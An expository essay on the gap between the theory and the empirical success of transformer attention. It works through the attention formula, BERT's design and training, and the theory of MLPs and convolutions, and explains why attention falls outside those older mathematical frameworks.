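# Why theory of attention lags its empirical success, and what probing BERT adds

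## Attention, BERT and the gap in theory

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, passes information between the words of a text. It works very well, but the mathematics that would explain why has always lagged. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020) pointed out in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* that mathematicians already had theories of two older building blocks, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) and the convolution. An MLP stacks layers of weighted sums with a fixed nonlinear function after each, and a convolution slides one small set of weights across an image or a sentence. Attention was not an instance of any existing block, so those theories did not apply to it. Researchers instead had intuition and a growing number of experiments, known as "Bertology", on BERT, a transformer that Google released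 in 2018.

The claim was a little too strong even then. The same paper traces attention back to a 1964 statistical estimator, which predicts an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on similar cases. It also lists five other theoretical studies of attention from 2020 alone. Seven months later, in *On the Regularity of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) dropped the contrast with older blocks and the remark about Bertology. They wrote only that a lot about attention's mathematical properties was not well understood.

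That milder version has held up. In *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT and concluded that it clearly works, but that it is "less clear why". In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory but concede that no unified framework explains why neural networks succeed. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against what transformers actually did, and no single theory matched the results.

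Anyone with access to a network can record every number inside it, and the training procedure is explicit. But *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that knowing the procedure does not fully explain which internal representations emerge from it. Simon and colleagues attribute this difficulty to complexity rather than to an inability to see inside the networks.

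### The attention formula

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its token vector. Each layer then replaces these vectors with new ones. Attention is the part of each layer where one token's vector can affect another's.

An attention head multiplies every token vector by three matrices of learned numbers. The results are the token's query, its key and its value. To find how much token A should draw on token B, the head takes the dot product of A's query and B's key: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A high score means a good match. A function called softmax then turns A's scores into shares, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. These shares are the attention weights. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and A's output is the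 average of all the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and with *d* for the length of a query or key, the whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In this example, three tokens, A, B and C, have two-dimensional vectors. The query matrix swaps a vector's two coordinates, the key matrix leaves the vector unchanged, and the value matrix multiplies it by ten.

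| Token | Vector | Query | Key | Value | Scores for A, B, C | Attention weights on A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | (6.0, 8.0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 1, 0, 1 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | (8.0, 6.0) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 10) | 1, 1, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | (7.5, 7.5) |

For token A, the scores are 0, 1 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives 0, 0.71 and 0.71. The exponentials are 1, 2.03 and 2.03, which add up to 5.06, so the weights are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. The output is 0.20 × (10, 0) + 0.40 × (0, 10) + 0.40 × (10, 10), or (6, 8). Token A's second coordinate has gone from 0 to 8, all of it from B and C.

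Training fixes the three matrices, but the head computes new attention weights for each text. If C's vector changes from (1, 1) to (1, 3), A's weight on C rises from 0.40 to 0.73, even though the network's parameters stay the same.

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the first transformer as a translation system. Their reasons for it show what "mainly intuition" meant in practice. They gave a sensible argument for dividing by √*d*, but introduced it with the words "we suspect". If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Their heads used *d* = 64, so scores of around 8 or −8 would be common. When there are only two tokens and one scores 8 above the other, it takes 99.97 per cent of the weight. Small changes to the scores then hardly alter the weights,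 which makes training difficult because it relies on many small changes. Dividing by √64 brings the typical size of a score back to about 1.

"Attention Is All You Need" uses eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, then concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. The paper's reason for using several heads is that they can pick up different information from different places, whereas a single head has to average everything together. Its case for attention over recurrence and convolution is that shorter paths between tokens should make long-range connections easier to learn. Attention links any two tokens in one step, whereas a recurrent network, which reads a text token by token, needs a number of steps that grows with the distance between them, and a convolutional network needs a stack of layers. This may be true, but it doesn't establish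 which connections a trained network will learn.

### The transformer block

Attention on its own only averages, so each layer of a transformer, usually called a block, follows it with an MLP that acts on every token separately with the same weights. In the 2017 model, the MLP expands a token vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets negative values to zero and compresses the result back to 512.

Attention and the MLP each have a residual connection, which adds the operation's input to its output. In the example above, token A would leave the attention step with (1, 0) + (6, 8) = (7, 8) instead of (6, 8), so the new vector still includes the old one. Layer normalisation then rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. Theorists often simplify the block. The 2020 model of Vuckovic and colleagues covers attention and the MLP but omits residual connections and layer normalisation, so its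 theorems describe a simplified transformer.

The attention formula does not take word order into account. If the inputs A, B and C are shuffled, the same three outputs come back, shuffled in the same way. A network built from these parts alone would give "dog" the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a vector encoding position to each token vector before the first block. They built the position vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Learning the position vectors during training gave nearly identical results, but they kept the waves because these might extend to texts longer than any in training.

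### BERT

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, kept this design almost unchanged but altered the training. BERT-base, the smaller of their two main models, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. Its token vectors hold 768 numbers, and it has 110 million parameters, a size the team chose to match OpenAI's first GPT model. BERT learns its position vectors.

BERT's main training task is filling in blanks. The procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, and BERT must predict the originals from the context on both sides. If the procedure picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a special mask symbol 80 per cent of the time, replaces it with a random word such as "apple" 10 per cent of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10 per cent. The procedure varies the replacement because the mask symbol never appears when people use the finished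 model, and a network trained to predict only at mask symbols might do badly without them. The input also doesn't show which tokens BERT will have to predict, so it has to keep a useful vector for every one.

In the second task, the model is given two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source text. In half of the examples it did, and in the rest the second passage is chosen at random. BERT-base trained on both tasks for four days, on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Users then adapt the model by training it a little further on labelled examples of the task they want it to do. Devlin and colleagues set records on eleven language tasks this way.

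To test how much reading in both directions mattered, Devlin and colleagues compared a two-directional version of BERT-base with one that could use only the words to the left, training both without the second-passage task. With only the words to the left, the score for finding the answer to a question in a passage fell from 87.9 to 77.8, and accuracy at recognising paraphrases fell from 86.5 to 77.5. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only slightly, from 92.6 to 92.1.

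Today's large language models nevertheless work left to right. They learn to predict the next token and generate text the same way. This requires only a small change to attention. Before the softmax, the head sets every score for a later token to minus infinity, which makes the weight on that token zero. In the worked example, token A could then attend only to itself, so its output would be (10, 0). Token B would put a weight of 0.67 on A and 0.33 on itself, giving (6.7, 3.3). Token C's output would not change, because no tokens come after it.

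Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, observe that left-to-right models displaced the older two-part design, with one network to read and another to write, without a rigorous comparison. Controlled comparisons with BERT's design are also recent, and *Seq vs Seq* (2025) presents the first suite of BERT-style and left-to-right models that share data, architecture and training recipe. Some models have also moved away from the 2017 formula. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters that uses softmax attention in only one layer out of four. The other three use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, and the model has no position vectors. Results about BERT's heads may hold for such a model, but researchers would have to test them.

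### Three kinds of answer

People who ask why attention works may want different kinds of explanation. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. How does a transformer get this right?

One possible answer is a theorem about a whole class of networks. Altabaa and colleagues recount a result by Yang, Chiang and Angluin that left-to-right transformers with "hard" attention, in which each head puts all its weight on a single token, recognise exactly the star-free languages. Roughly, these are the sets of strings that a rule about the order of symbols can pick out, without counting in cycles. The set of brackets nested to a fixed depth, a fair stand-in for clauses inside clauses, is star-free, but the set of strings with an even number of 1s is not. The theorem holds for every network in the class, which no experiment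 could show. But it doesn't cover BERT, whose heads spread their weight over many tokens and attend to tokens in both directions. The theorem is also about expressivity, meaning what a network can compute for some setting of its parameters. Altabaa and colleagues note that far less work exists on learnability, meaning whether training on finite data ever finds that setting.

Another answer is a regularity measured in a trained network. Rogers and colleagues report that BERT takes subject-verb agreement into account when it fills in a missing verb, even in meaningless sentences and when a distracting clause separates the subject from the verb. This is evidence about BERT itself rather than an idealised model, but it covers only the cases tested. Rogers and colleagues also warn against reading too much into good scores. BERT labels names well, yet swapping one name for another changed 85 per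 cent of its predictions in a task about which words refer to the same person or thing. The regularity also doesn't show how BERT finds the right verb. One of the surveyed studies found that attention weights were weak indicators of agreement, close to what an even spread over all tokens would give.

The third answer is a mechanism, an account of the steps by which the network produces its output. For the cabinet sentence, it would have to identify the components that carry the plural from "keys" to the position of the verb, and those that turn it into a preference for "are" over "is". It would also have to predict what happens when a researcher alters one of them. Maps of attention weights can generate plausible hypotheses about the computation but do not reverse-engineer it, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out. Researchers have mechanisms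 for some simpler behaviours. In the best known, which *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes in its survey of the field, two attention heads work in sequence to continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the heads lead the network to predict B.

In 2020, Vuckovic and colleagues wanted theorems and found Bertology, which consisted mostly of measured regularities, insufficient. They said little about mechanisms when contrasting the two. The main studies of circuits in transformers, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, came later, in 2021 and 2022.

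## What theory says about multilayer perceptrons and convolutions

In 2020, Vuckovic and colleagues credited two 1989 papers on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and two 2016 papers on convolutions with explaining each operation as an instance of a broader mathematical object. A fuller theory would also explain what a network built from the operation can represent, what training finds, and how much data training needs. For MLPs and convolutions, mathematicians have good answers about the mathematical object and what the networks can represent. Their answers about training and data are more recent and depend on strong assumptions.

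### What an MLP can represent

An MLP with one hidden layer computes a sum with one term for each of its N hidden units, where σ is the fixed nonlinear function and each b is a constant:

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Each unit is a ridge function, meaning that it varies along only one direction in the input space. In *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, Mallat (2016) considers networks with one hidden layer well understood as sums of ridge functions, but says this approach does not extend to deeper networks.

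The classic result about such sums is the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko (1989) proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. For every continuous function f on a cube and every tolerance ε, there is some number of hidden units and some setting of the weights for which G(x) is within ε of f(x) everywhere on the cube. The function σ can be any continuous function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar theorem for a much wider class of target functions, including ones with jumps.

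The idea is easiest to see with relu(x), the function in the 2017 transformer's MLPs that sets negative values to zero. Three copies make a bump:

relu(x) − 2relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2)

When x is below 0, every term is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first term is active, so the sum rises from 0 to 1. Between 1 and 2 the sum is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which falls back to 0, and beyond 2 the three terms cancel. Narrower copies of this bump can approximate a function f if one is centred at each point of a fine grid and its height is set to the value of f there. Their sum connects these values with straight lines. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, bumps spaced 0.1 apart keep the error below about 0.0025, and halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter.

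Relu doesn't satisfy Cybenko's condition, because it grows without limit. But relu(x) − relu(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so his theorem also covers relu networks, with two relu units replacing each of his units.

Grids become very large as the number of dimensions grows. Eleven points are enough for the example above, but a grid with eleven points along each of ten dimensions has about 26 billion. Cybenko's proof avoids grids by using contradiction. If networks could not approximate some continuous function, some nonzero weighting of the points of the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, would make every network's output average to zero. Very large network weights turn a hidden unit into a sharp step, so this weighting would also have to total zero on every part of the cube that a flat cut can separate. Only a weighting that is zero everywhere does this, so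 no such function exists.

This argument does not construct a network or count its units. Cybenko acknowledged that he had "focused only on existence" and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The proof also does not address training. It assumes the target function is known everywhere, whereas a real network learns from a finite set of examples. Transformers also have a universal approximation theorem, so the theory of attention does not obviously lag behind that of MLPs in this respect.

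### What training finds in very wide MLPs

Training usually works by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each reducing the error a little. The error is a complicated function of the parameters, and gradient descent might slow down or stop at many points. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) avoids this difficulty by tracking changes in the function the network computes, rather than changes in its parameters.

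Suppose gradient descent corrects an error at the input x′. The output at another input x will usually move too, because the two outputs depend on the same parameters. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly they are tied together:

K(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

The sum runs over every parameter θₚ in the network. With squared error and n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the output at any x then changes at the rate

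df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

For example, the straight line f(x) = wx + b has the kernel K(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. We train it on one example, with a target of 1 at x = 1, starting from w = b = 0. Since K(1, 1) = 2 and K(2, 1) = 3, the output at x = 2 changes 1.5 times as fast as the output at x = 1. When f(1) reaches its target, f(2) has reached 1.5, so the kernel has determined the prediction at a point where there was no training data.

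The kernel of the straight line never changes, because the output is linear in w and b. This is no longer true with even one hidden unit. If f(x) = a·relu(wx), then for positive w and positive inputs the kernel is (a² + w²)xx′, so it changes whenever training changes a or w, which makes the equation much harder to solve.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the difficulty disappears as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, if the network starts from random Gaussian weights and divides each layer's weighted sums by the square root of the width of the layer below. In that limit, the kernel follows a fixed formula that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the spread of the initial weights, and it does not change during training. For squared error, the remaining error splits into separate components, each shrinking like e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. A component with λ = 1 falls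 to 1 per cent of its initial size in 4.6 units of time, while one with λ = 0.01 takes 460. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason to stop training early, since the network fits the dominant patterns in the data first.

This theory describes how networks train. When the kernel is positive definite, gradient descent on squared error converges to the best possible fit. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel is positive definite for inputs on a sphere and any suitable nonlinear function that isn't a polynomial. They also found that wide networks trained on handwritten digits behaved much as the infinite-width limit predicts. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the kernel also closely approximates a wide network's error on new data, so statisticians can study the network through kernel regression, a much older method. Similar results hold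 for other architectures, and infinite-width limits exist for attention too.

Jacot and colleagues note that the wider a hidden layer is, the less each unit in it changes during training. Together the small changes have a large effect on the output, but each unit still computes roughly what it did at random initialisation. This behaviour is a poor model of BERT, whose internal vectors interest researchers because training has made them reflect things like grammatical agreement.

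Kernel methods also have proven limits. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) describes two results from 2019. Wei and colleagues constructed a task on which a neural network provably needs fewer examples than its neural tangent kernel. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proved a lower bound on the number of examples any kernel method needs to learn certain logical functions.

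### A limit in which the units do change

A different way of taking the limit lets the hidden units move. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied MLPs with one hidden layer and divided the sum over the N hidden units by N instead of by √N. Under division by √N, if each unit shifts by 1/√N in a helpful direction, the output shifts by N × (1/√N) ÷ √N = 1, so the network can learn with its units barely moving. Under division by N, the output shifts by the average of the units' shifts, so the units have to move by about 1 to produce the same change.

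Mei and colleagues compare the hidden units to particles in a gas, with each unit's weights as its position. When there are very many units, a density describes the whole gas, and a differential equation describes how that density changes during training. Each particle moves down a gradient that depends on the positions of all the others. The equation doesn't include the number of units, so beyond a certain size, adding units hardly changes how training proceeds. This helps explain why oversized networks don't do worse than smaller ones.

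In this limit the error is a convex function of the density, so every local minimum is a global one. Mei and colleagues explain that training may still not find the best network. Particles can't jump from one place to another, so gradient descent can't make every change to the density that would reduce the error. They prove that a version of training with added random noise converges in a number of steps that does not depend on N, but it minimises the error plus terms for the size and spread of the weights.

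Mei and colleagues tested the equation on two classes of random points in 40 dimensions, with the same centre but different spreads. As a network with 800 hidden units trained, the distribution of the lengths of its weight vectors closely followed the prediction. But they acknowledge that their examples "are not realistic", and the data are extremely simple. The theory allows features to develop, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than the ones people use, and it assumes that training never uses the same example twice.

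### Why convolution is the right operation for shifts

Convolution has a sharper definition than the MLP, because it is the only linear operation that treats every position alike. To prove this, let L be a linear map from signals to signals that commutes with shifts, meaning that shifting a signal and then applying L gives the same result as applying L and then shifting. We assume the positions lie on a ring, which avoids trouble at the edges. Let Sᵥ be a shift by v places, let δ be the signal that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, and let w = Lδ be L's response to that spike.

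Any signal x is a sum of shifted spikes, x = Σᵥ x(v)Sᵥδ. Because L is linear and commutes with shifts,

Lx = Σᵥ x(v)L(Sᵥδ) = Σᵥ x(v)Sᵥ(Lδ) = Σᵥ x(v)Sᵥw

At position u, this gives

(Lx)(u) = Σᵥ x(v)w(u − v)

which is the formula for a convolution with the filter w. On a ring of 1,000 positions, an arbitrary linear map has a million weights. Requiring it to commute with shifts leaves 1,000, and practical networks cut this further by using short filters.

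For instance, a filter that subtracts from each value the one to its left turns (0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 5, 0, −5, 0, 0), marking the two edges of the block of 5s. If the block shifts one place to the right, the marks shift with it.

This property is a form of equivariance. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, call a layer equivariant if transforming the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then transforming its output, though the two transformations may differ. Applying the same nonlinear function at every position also commutes with shifts, so a stack of convolutions and these functions is shift-equivariant, except for effects at the edges of the image. This suits most perception tasks, because moving an object slightly rarely changes what it is.

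Ordinary convolutions are not equivariant to rotation. A filter that responds to vertical edges will miss them when the image is turned on its side. Cohen and Welling fixed this by applying each filter at four orientations, 90 degrees apart, which gives four output maps instead of one. When the image turns by 90 degrees, each map turns too and the four swap places in a fixed order. Filters in the next layer cover all four maps and are applied at the same four orientations. Adding mirrored copies of the filters gives eight maps. Their networks reached an error of 2.28 per cent on rotated handwritten digits, the best result at the time.

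Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, describes a theorem by Kondor and Trivedi that extends the argument about shifts to other groups of symmetries. They proved that a network is equivariant to a group if and only if it has a convolutional structure, so a designer who knows the symmetry of a problem can derive the form of the network from it. The theorem characterizes convolutions well, but it doesn't determine which filters a network will learn.

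### Scattering and small deformations

Real images vary in more ways than shifts and rotations. People write the same digit with different slants and proportions, and a useful representation should change only a little when the digit's shape does. But it should not ignore deformation altogether, because enough deformation turns a 1 into a 7. Bruna and Mallat (2012) made this precise in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* by requiring that the distance between the representations of an image and its deformed copy be at most proportional to the amount of stretching.

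A Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different frequencies, does not give a description that is stable under both shifts and small stretches. The strengths of the waves stay the same when the image shifts. But stretching the image by 1 per cent changes a frequency of 1,000 by about 10, which can be enough to make the strengths at high frequencies differ considerably from those of the original image.

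Bruna and Mallat used wavelets instead, which are short waves confined to a small area. Their scattering network first convolves the image with wavelets of many sizes and orientations. Averaging the result directly would be useless, because positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel and the average over the whole image is always zero. So the network takes absolute values first and then averages over a window. Averaging blurs away detail, and to recover some of it the network applies a second round of wavelets and absolute values before averaging:

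| |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ

Here ⋆ is convolution, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, and φ is the averaging window. The formula describes a small convolutional network in which each part has a stated purpose. The absolute value is essentially the only nonlinear step that meets the mathematical conditions Bruna and Mallat list.

Mallat bounds how much the output can change when the image deforms. Apart from a smaller term that he leaves out, the bound is proportional to the largest displacement divided by the window's width, plus the largest amount of local stretching. If the window is 64 pixels wide and the whole image moves by 2 pixels, the displacement term is 2/64, or about 0.03, and the stretching term is zero.

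The wavelets in a scattering network are fixed in advance, yet a simple classifier on top of the network matched the best results of the time on handwritten digits. This is good evidence that stability under small deformations explains much of what a convolutional network does on such images. The explanation is weaker for more complicated images. When Mallat tried to rebuild images from their scattering coefficients, textures came back well, but a picture of a motorcycle lost patterns that matter for recognising it.

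He then suggests that trained networks extend the same scheme to richer symmetries, which grow from layer to layer. If they do, every layer is a generalised convolution. But he says deep networks in general need not satisfy this condition for anything beyond shifts, and his paper deliberately leaves out how training finds the weights.

### How much data the two networks need

Practitioners have long believed that convolutional networks need fewer examples than fully connected ones (MLPs) because their structure suits images. Li and colleagues point out that nobody had proved this, and that a proof can't rely only on what each network can represent, because a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network by setting some weights to zero and making others equal. Any gap must therefore come from the architecture and the training procedure together.

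The proof starts from a symmetry of training. When a fully connected network starts with random Gaussian weights and trains by ordinary gradient descent, rotating all training and test inputs in the same way doesn't change its predictions, apart from the randomness of the initial weights. This is because the inputs enter the network only through dot products with the first-layer weights, and the Gaussian distribution has no preferred direction.

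A simple example shows how this symmetry reduces accuracy. Let each input be a list of *d* numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 or −1, and let the label be the sign of that number. After fewer than *d*/2 training examples, at least half of all new inputs have their nonzero entry in a position where no training input had one, so their dot product with every training input is zero. Because of the symmetry, the prediction can depend only on those dot products. The network therefore can't distinguish 1 from −1 on these inputs and gets half of them wrong. With *d* = 1,000 and 499 examples, its expected error is at least 25 per cent.

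In the main theorem, each input consists of 2*d* independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates whether the sum of squares is larger for the first half than for the second. The number of examples a fully connected network needs to reach a fixed accuracy grows like *d*², whatever its depth or width. For a two-layer convolutional network, the number does not depend on *d*. The fully connected network is in effect learning every rotated version of the task at once. Rotations in *d* dimensions have *d*(*d* − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, which is 499,500 for *d* = 1,000, and each label provides at most one bit of information about which version is correct.

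Some popular training methods, such as Adam, break the symmetry under rotation because they adjust the step size separately for each parameter. They still give the same results if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way. For these methods, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap between fully connected and convolutional networks. Their task is to tell whether two white pixels on a black line are adjacent or have one pixel between them. On a line of 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter. Nine examples are enough to give a two-layer convolutional network that fits its training data a 99 per cent chance of getting everything right.

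These theorems compare the two architectures on chosen tasks, neither of which is ordinary image recognition. Li and colleagues did test the first task on photographs, but they labelled each one artificially, by whether its first colour channel was stronger overall than its second. Convolutional networks with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected networks with up to 10,000 units per layer. People still have to find out by experiment how many examples a network needs to recognise a cat.

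### How far the contrast of 2020 holds

Vuckovic and colleagues had good grounds for saying that MLPs and convolutions were better understood than attention as mathematical operations. Translation symmetry determines convolution almost uniquely, and nobody had a comparable result for attention. The contrast was much weaker for training. The best theory of wide MLPs shortly before their work described networks whose individual units hardly change during training, and the main alternative covered only a single hidden layer.

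Some researchers acknowledged that the theory of convolutional networks was incomplete. Mallat called his framework "only a first step towards a full mathematical understanding". Cohen and Welling wrote that a strong theory of network design "is currently lacking". Bruna and Mallat observed in 2012 that people mostly chose the number of layers and the filters through numerical experiments that required a lot of expertise. Users of convolutional networks then, much like users of attention in 2020, had a method that worked and a large collection of experiments.

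*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a more recent book-length survey, similarly concludes that the success of deep learning "exceeds the explanatory reach of any single classical framework". Its examples of partial theories include the fixed-kernel theorems, which may explain why training converges in wide networks but not how they learn features, and the classical bounds on a network's error on new data, which may be correct but too loose to be informative when the network fits its training data perfectly.

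The gap in MLP theory also matters for transformers, because every transformer block contains an MLP. In a block of the 2017 model with one attention step, the query, key, value and output matrices hold about 1.05 million weights, and the MLP holds about 2.1 million. Even a complete theory of attention would therefore not cover about two-thirds of those weights.

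## Why attention does not fit the older theories

Four properties of attention support the view of Vuckovic and colleagues that it is not an instance of any older building block, though each separates attention from the older operations less clearly than it first appears to. Attention computes its mixing weights from the input, works on collections of any size, and has no overall limit on its sensitivity to small changes. Its behaviour in very wide networks also depends on the number of heads.

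### Weights computed from the input

A trained convolution applies the same filter to every image, whereas attention computes a new filter for each input. *Transformers in Vision* (2021), a survey, describes this as the main difference between the two operations.

This makes attention nonlinear even without the softmax. If X is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, removing the softmax and the scaling leaves

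(XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ(XW_V)

Without the softmax, attention multiplies three copies of X, so its output is cubic in the input. For example, if two tokens are the numbers 1 and 2, and the query, key and value matrices are all 1, the first token's scores are 1 and 2, and its output is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. If both tokens double, the scores become 4 and 8, and the output becomes 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40, which is eight times as large. A convolution's output would only double. With the softmax, the attention output more than doubles, from 1.73 to 3.96.

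Removing softmax simplifies attention and can also improve its accuracy. In *Infinite attention*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) got better accuracy on small photographs without softmax than with it, especially when they added layer normalisation. They compare attention without softmax to an MLP layer whose fixed nonlinear function is a cube.

An MLP can approximate these products, but it needs many hidden units and must be built for a fixed number of tokens.

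### Heads that imitate convolutions and MLPs

Attention heads can also perform older operations such as convolution. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes a 2020 construction by Cordonnier and colleagues in which each head looks at one fixed offset, such as "one pixel up and one to the left". The head's scores depend only on position and fall with distance from that offset. If the score drops by 10 for a neighbouring pixel, the neighbour gets about 0.00005 times the weight of the target. Nine such heads cover the nine positions of a 3 × 3 filter, and their value and output matrices supply the filter's weights. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) proves that K² heads are both sufficient and necessary for a K × K filter on single pixels, so a 5 × 5 filter needs 25.

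Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, did the same for MLPs. They add one extra token with a constant vector and let every other token attend only to itself and to this extra token. Suppose a hidden unit's weighted sum is x. The head gives the token a score of 0 for itself and −x for the extra token, so the token's weight on itself is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Its own value is x and the extra token's value is 0, which makes the output

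x/(1 + e^(−x))

This function, called SiLU, is smooth and similar to ReLU. At x = 2 it gives 1.76, and at x = −2 it gives −0.24. Each hidden unit needs its own head, so replacing the MLP in one block of the 2017 transformer would take 2,048 heads, but the block's attention layer has only eight.

These results show that convolutions and many MLPs are special cases of attention, so a theorem about either need not hold for attention in general. The constructions also remove distinctive features of attention. In the convolution construction, the weights no longer depend on what the tokens contain, and in the MLP construction, no information passes between the original tokens.

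SiLU weakens the argument from input-dependent weights. It multiplies x by a weight computed from x, so MLPs that use it have input-dependent weights too, though not *between tokens*. Some trained attention heads may also be close to convolutions. Hron and colleagues cite Cordonnier's team as reporting that attention layers often learn to compute something similar.

### Collections of any size, in any order

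Unlike an MLP, which has a fixed number of inputs, attention accepts any number of tokens, and reordering them only reorders the outputs in the same way. Shift symmetry was enough to determine the form of convolution, so one might hope that this larger symmetry would determine the form of attention.

For linear layers it allows far too little. Suppose a linear layer turns n numbers into n numbers and commutes with every shuffle. Its weight from one number to another must then be the same for every pair, and so must each number's weight on itself. All the layer can compute for the number xᵢ is

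a·xᵢ + b·(x₁ + … + xₙ)

A linear layer with shift symmetry has a whole filter of free weights, but one with symmetry under all shuffles of the tokens has only two. Attention is meant to favour some tokens over others, and the second kind of layer can't. If the layer doesn't have to be linear, symmetry under all shuffles allows a huge range of operations, and attention is only one of them.

Attention and convolution are also more alike than they seem. A convolution can slide over an image of any size, and real transformers such as BERT use position vectors, which break the shuffle symmetry.

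Vuckovic and colleagues dealt with size and order together by representing a text as a distribution, with an equal share of the total mass at each token vector. Without position vectors, attention depends only on this distribution, so the outputs do not change if every token appears twice. The distance between two texts is the least average distance that the mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is defined even when the texts have different lengths.

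They suggested applying the framework to negation. Language models often complete both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". The framework might predict how far the word "not" moves the network's vectors, but they left this for future work.

### How fast the output can change

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. In MLPs and convolutional networks with activation functions such as ReLU, each layer's weights can stretch a vector by at most some factor, and the product of these factors is such a constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that no such constant exists for standard attention.

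The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are zero, so its output is the plain average of the tokens. When the token moves slightly, its scores change in proportion to the other tokens, and the weights shift very quickly if those tokens are far apart. In one dimension, with the matrices set to 1, the output changes at a rate equal to the variance of all the tokens plus 1/N, where N is the number of tokens.

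For tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the first token's output changes at a rate of 67 per unit change in its position. If that token moves from 0 to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and its output rises from 0 to 5.8. With the other two tokens at 100 and −100, the rate is about 6,667, and it grows without limit as they move further apart.

Vuckovic and colleagues proved in the same summer that attention *is* Lipschitz. The two results are consistent because Vuckovic's team assumed that all token vectors lie in a bounded region, which limits their variance. Kim and colleagues also note that bounding the inputs restores a finite Lipschitz constant, though it depends on the size of the region.

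The constant can be far too large to be useful. In the one-dimensional example, if all keys and values lie between −3 and 3 and only the query changes, the output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the values under the attention weights, which is never more than 9. The general formula of Vuckovic and colleagues gives a bound of about 2.4 billion. The formula divides by the smallest possible value of the exponential of a score, so the bound grows exponentially as the region expands.

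Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, found much better bounds. In any bounded region, attention's Lipschitz constant grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens, so a text four times as long at most doubles the bound. They showed that this growth rate is tight for reasonable lengths, and that a different bound, which doesn't depend on length, holds for extremely long texts. Their experiments on BERT and GPT-2 support the theory.

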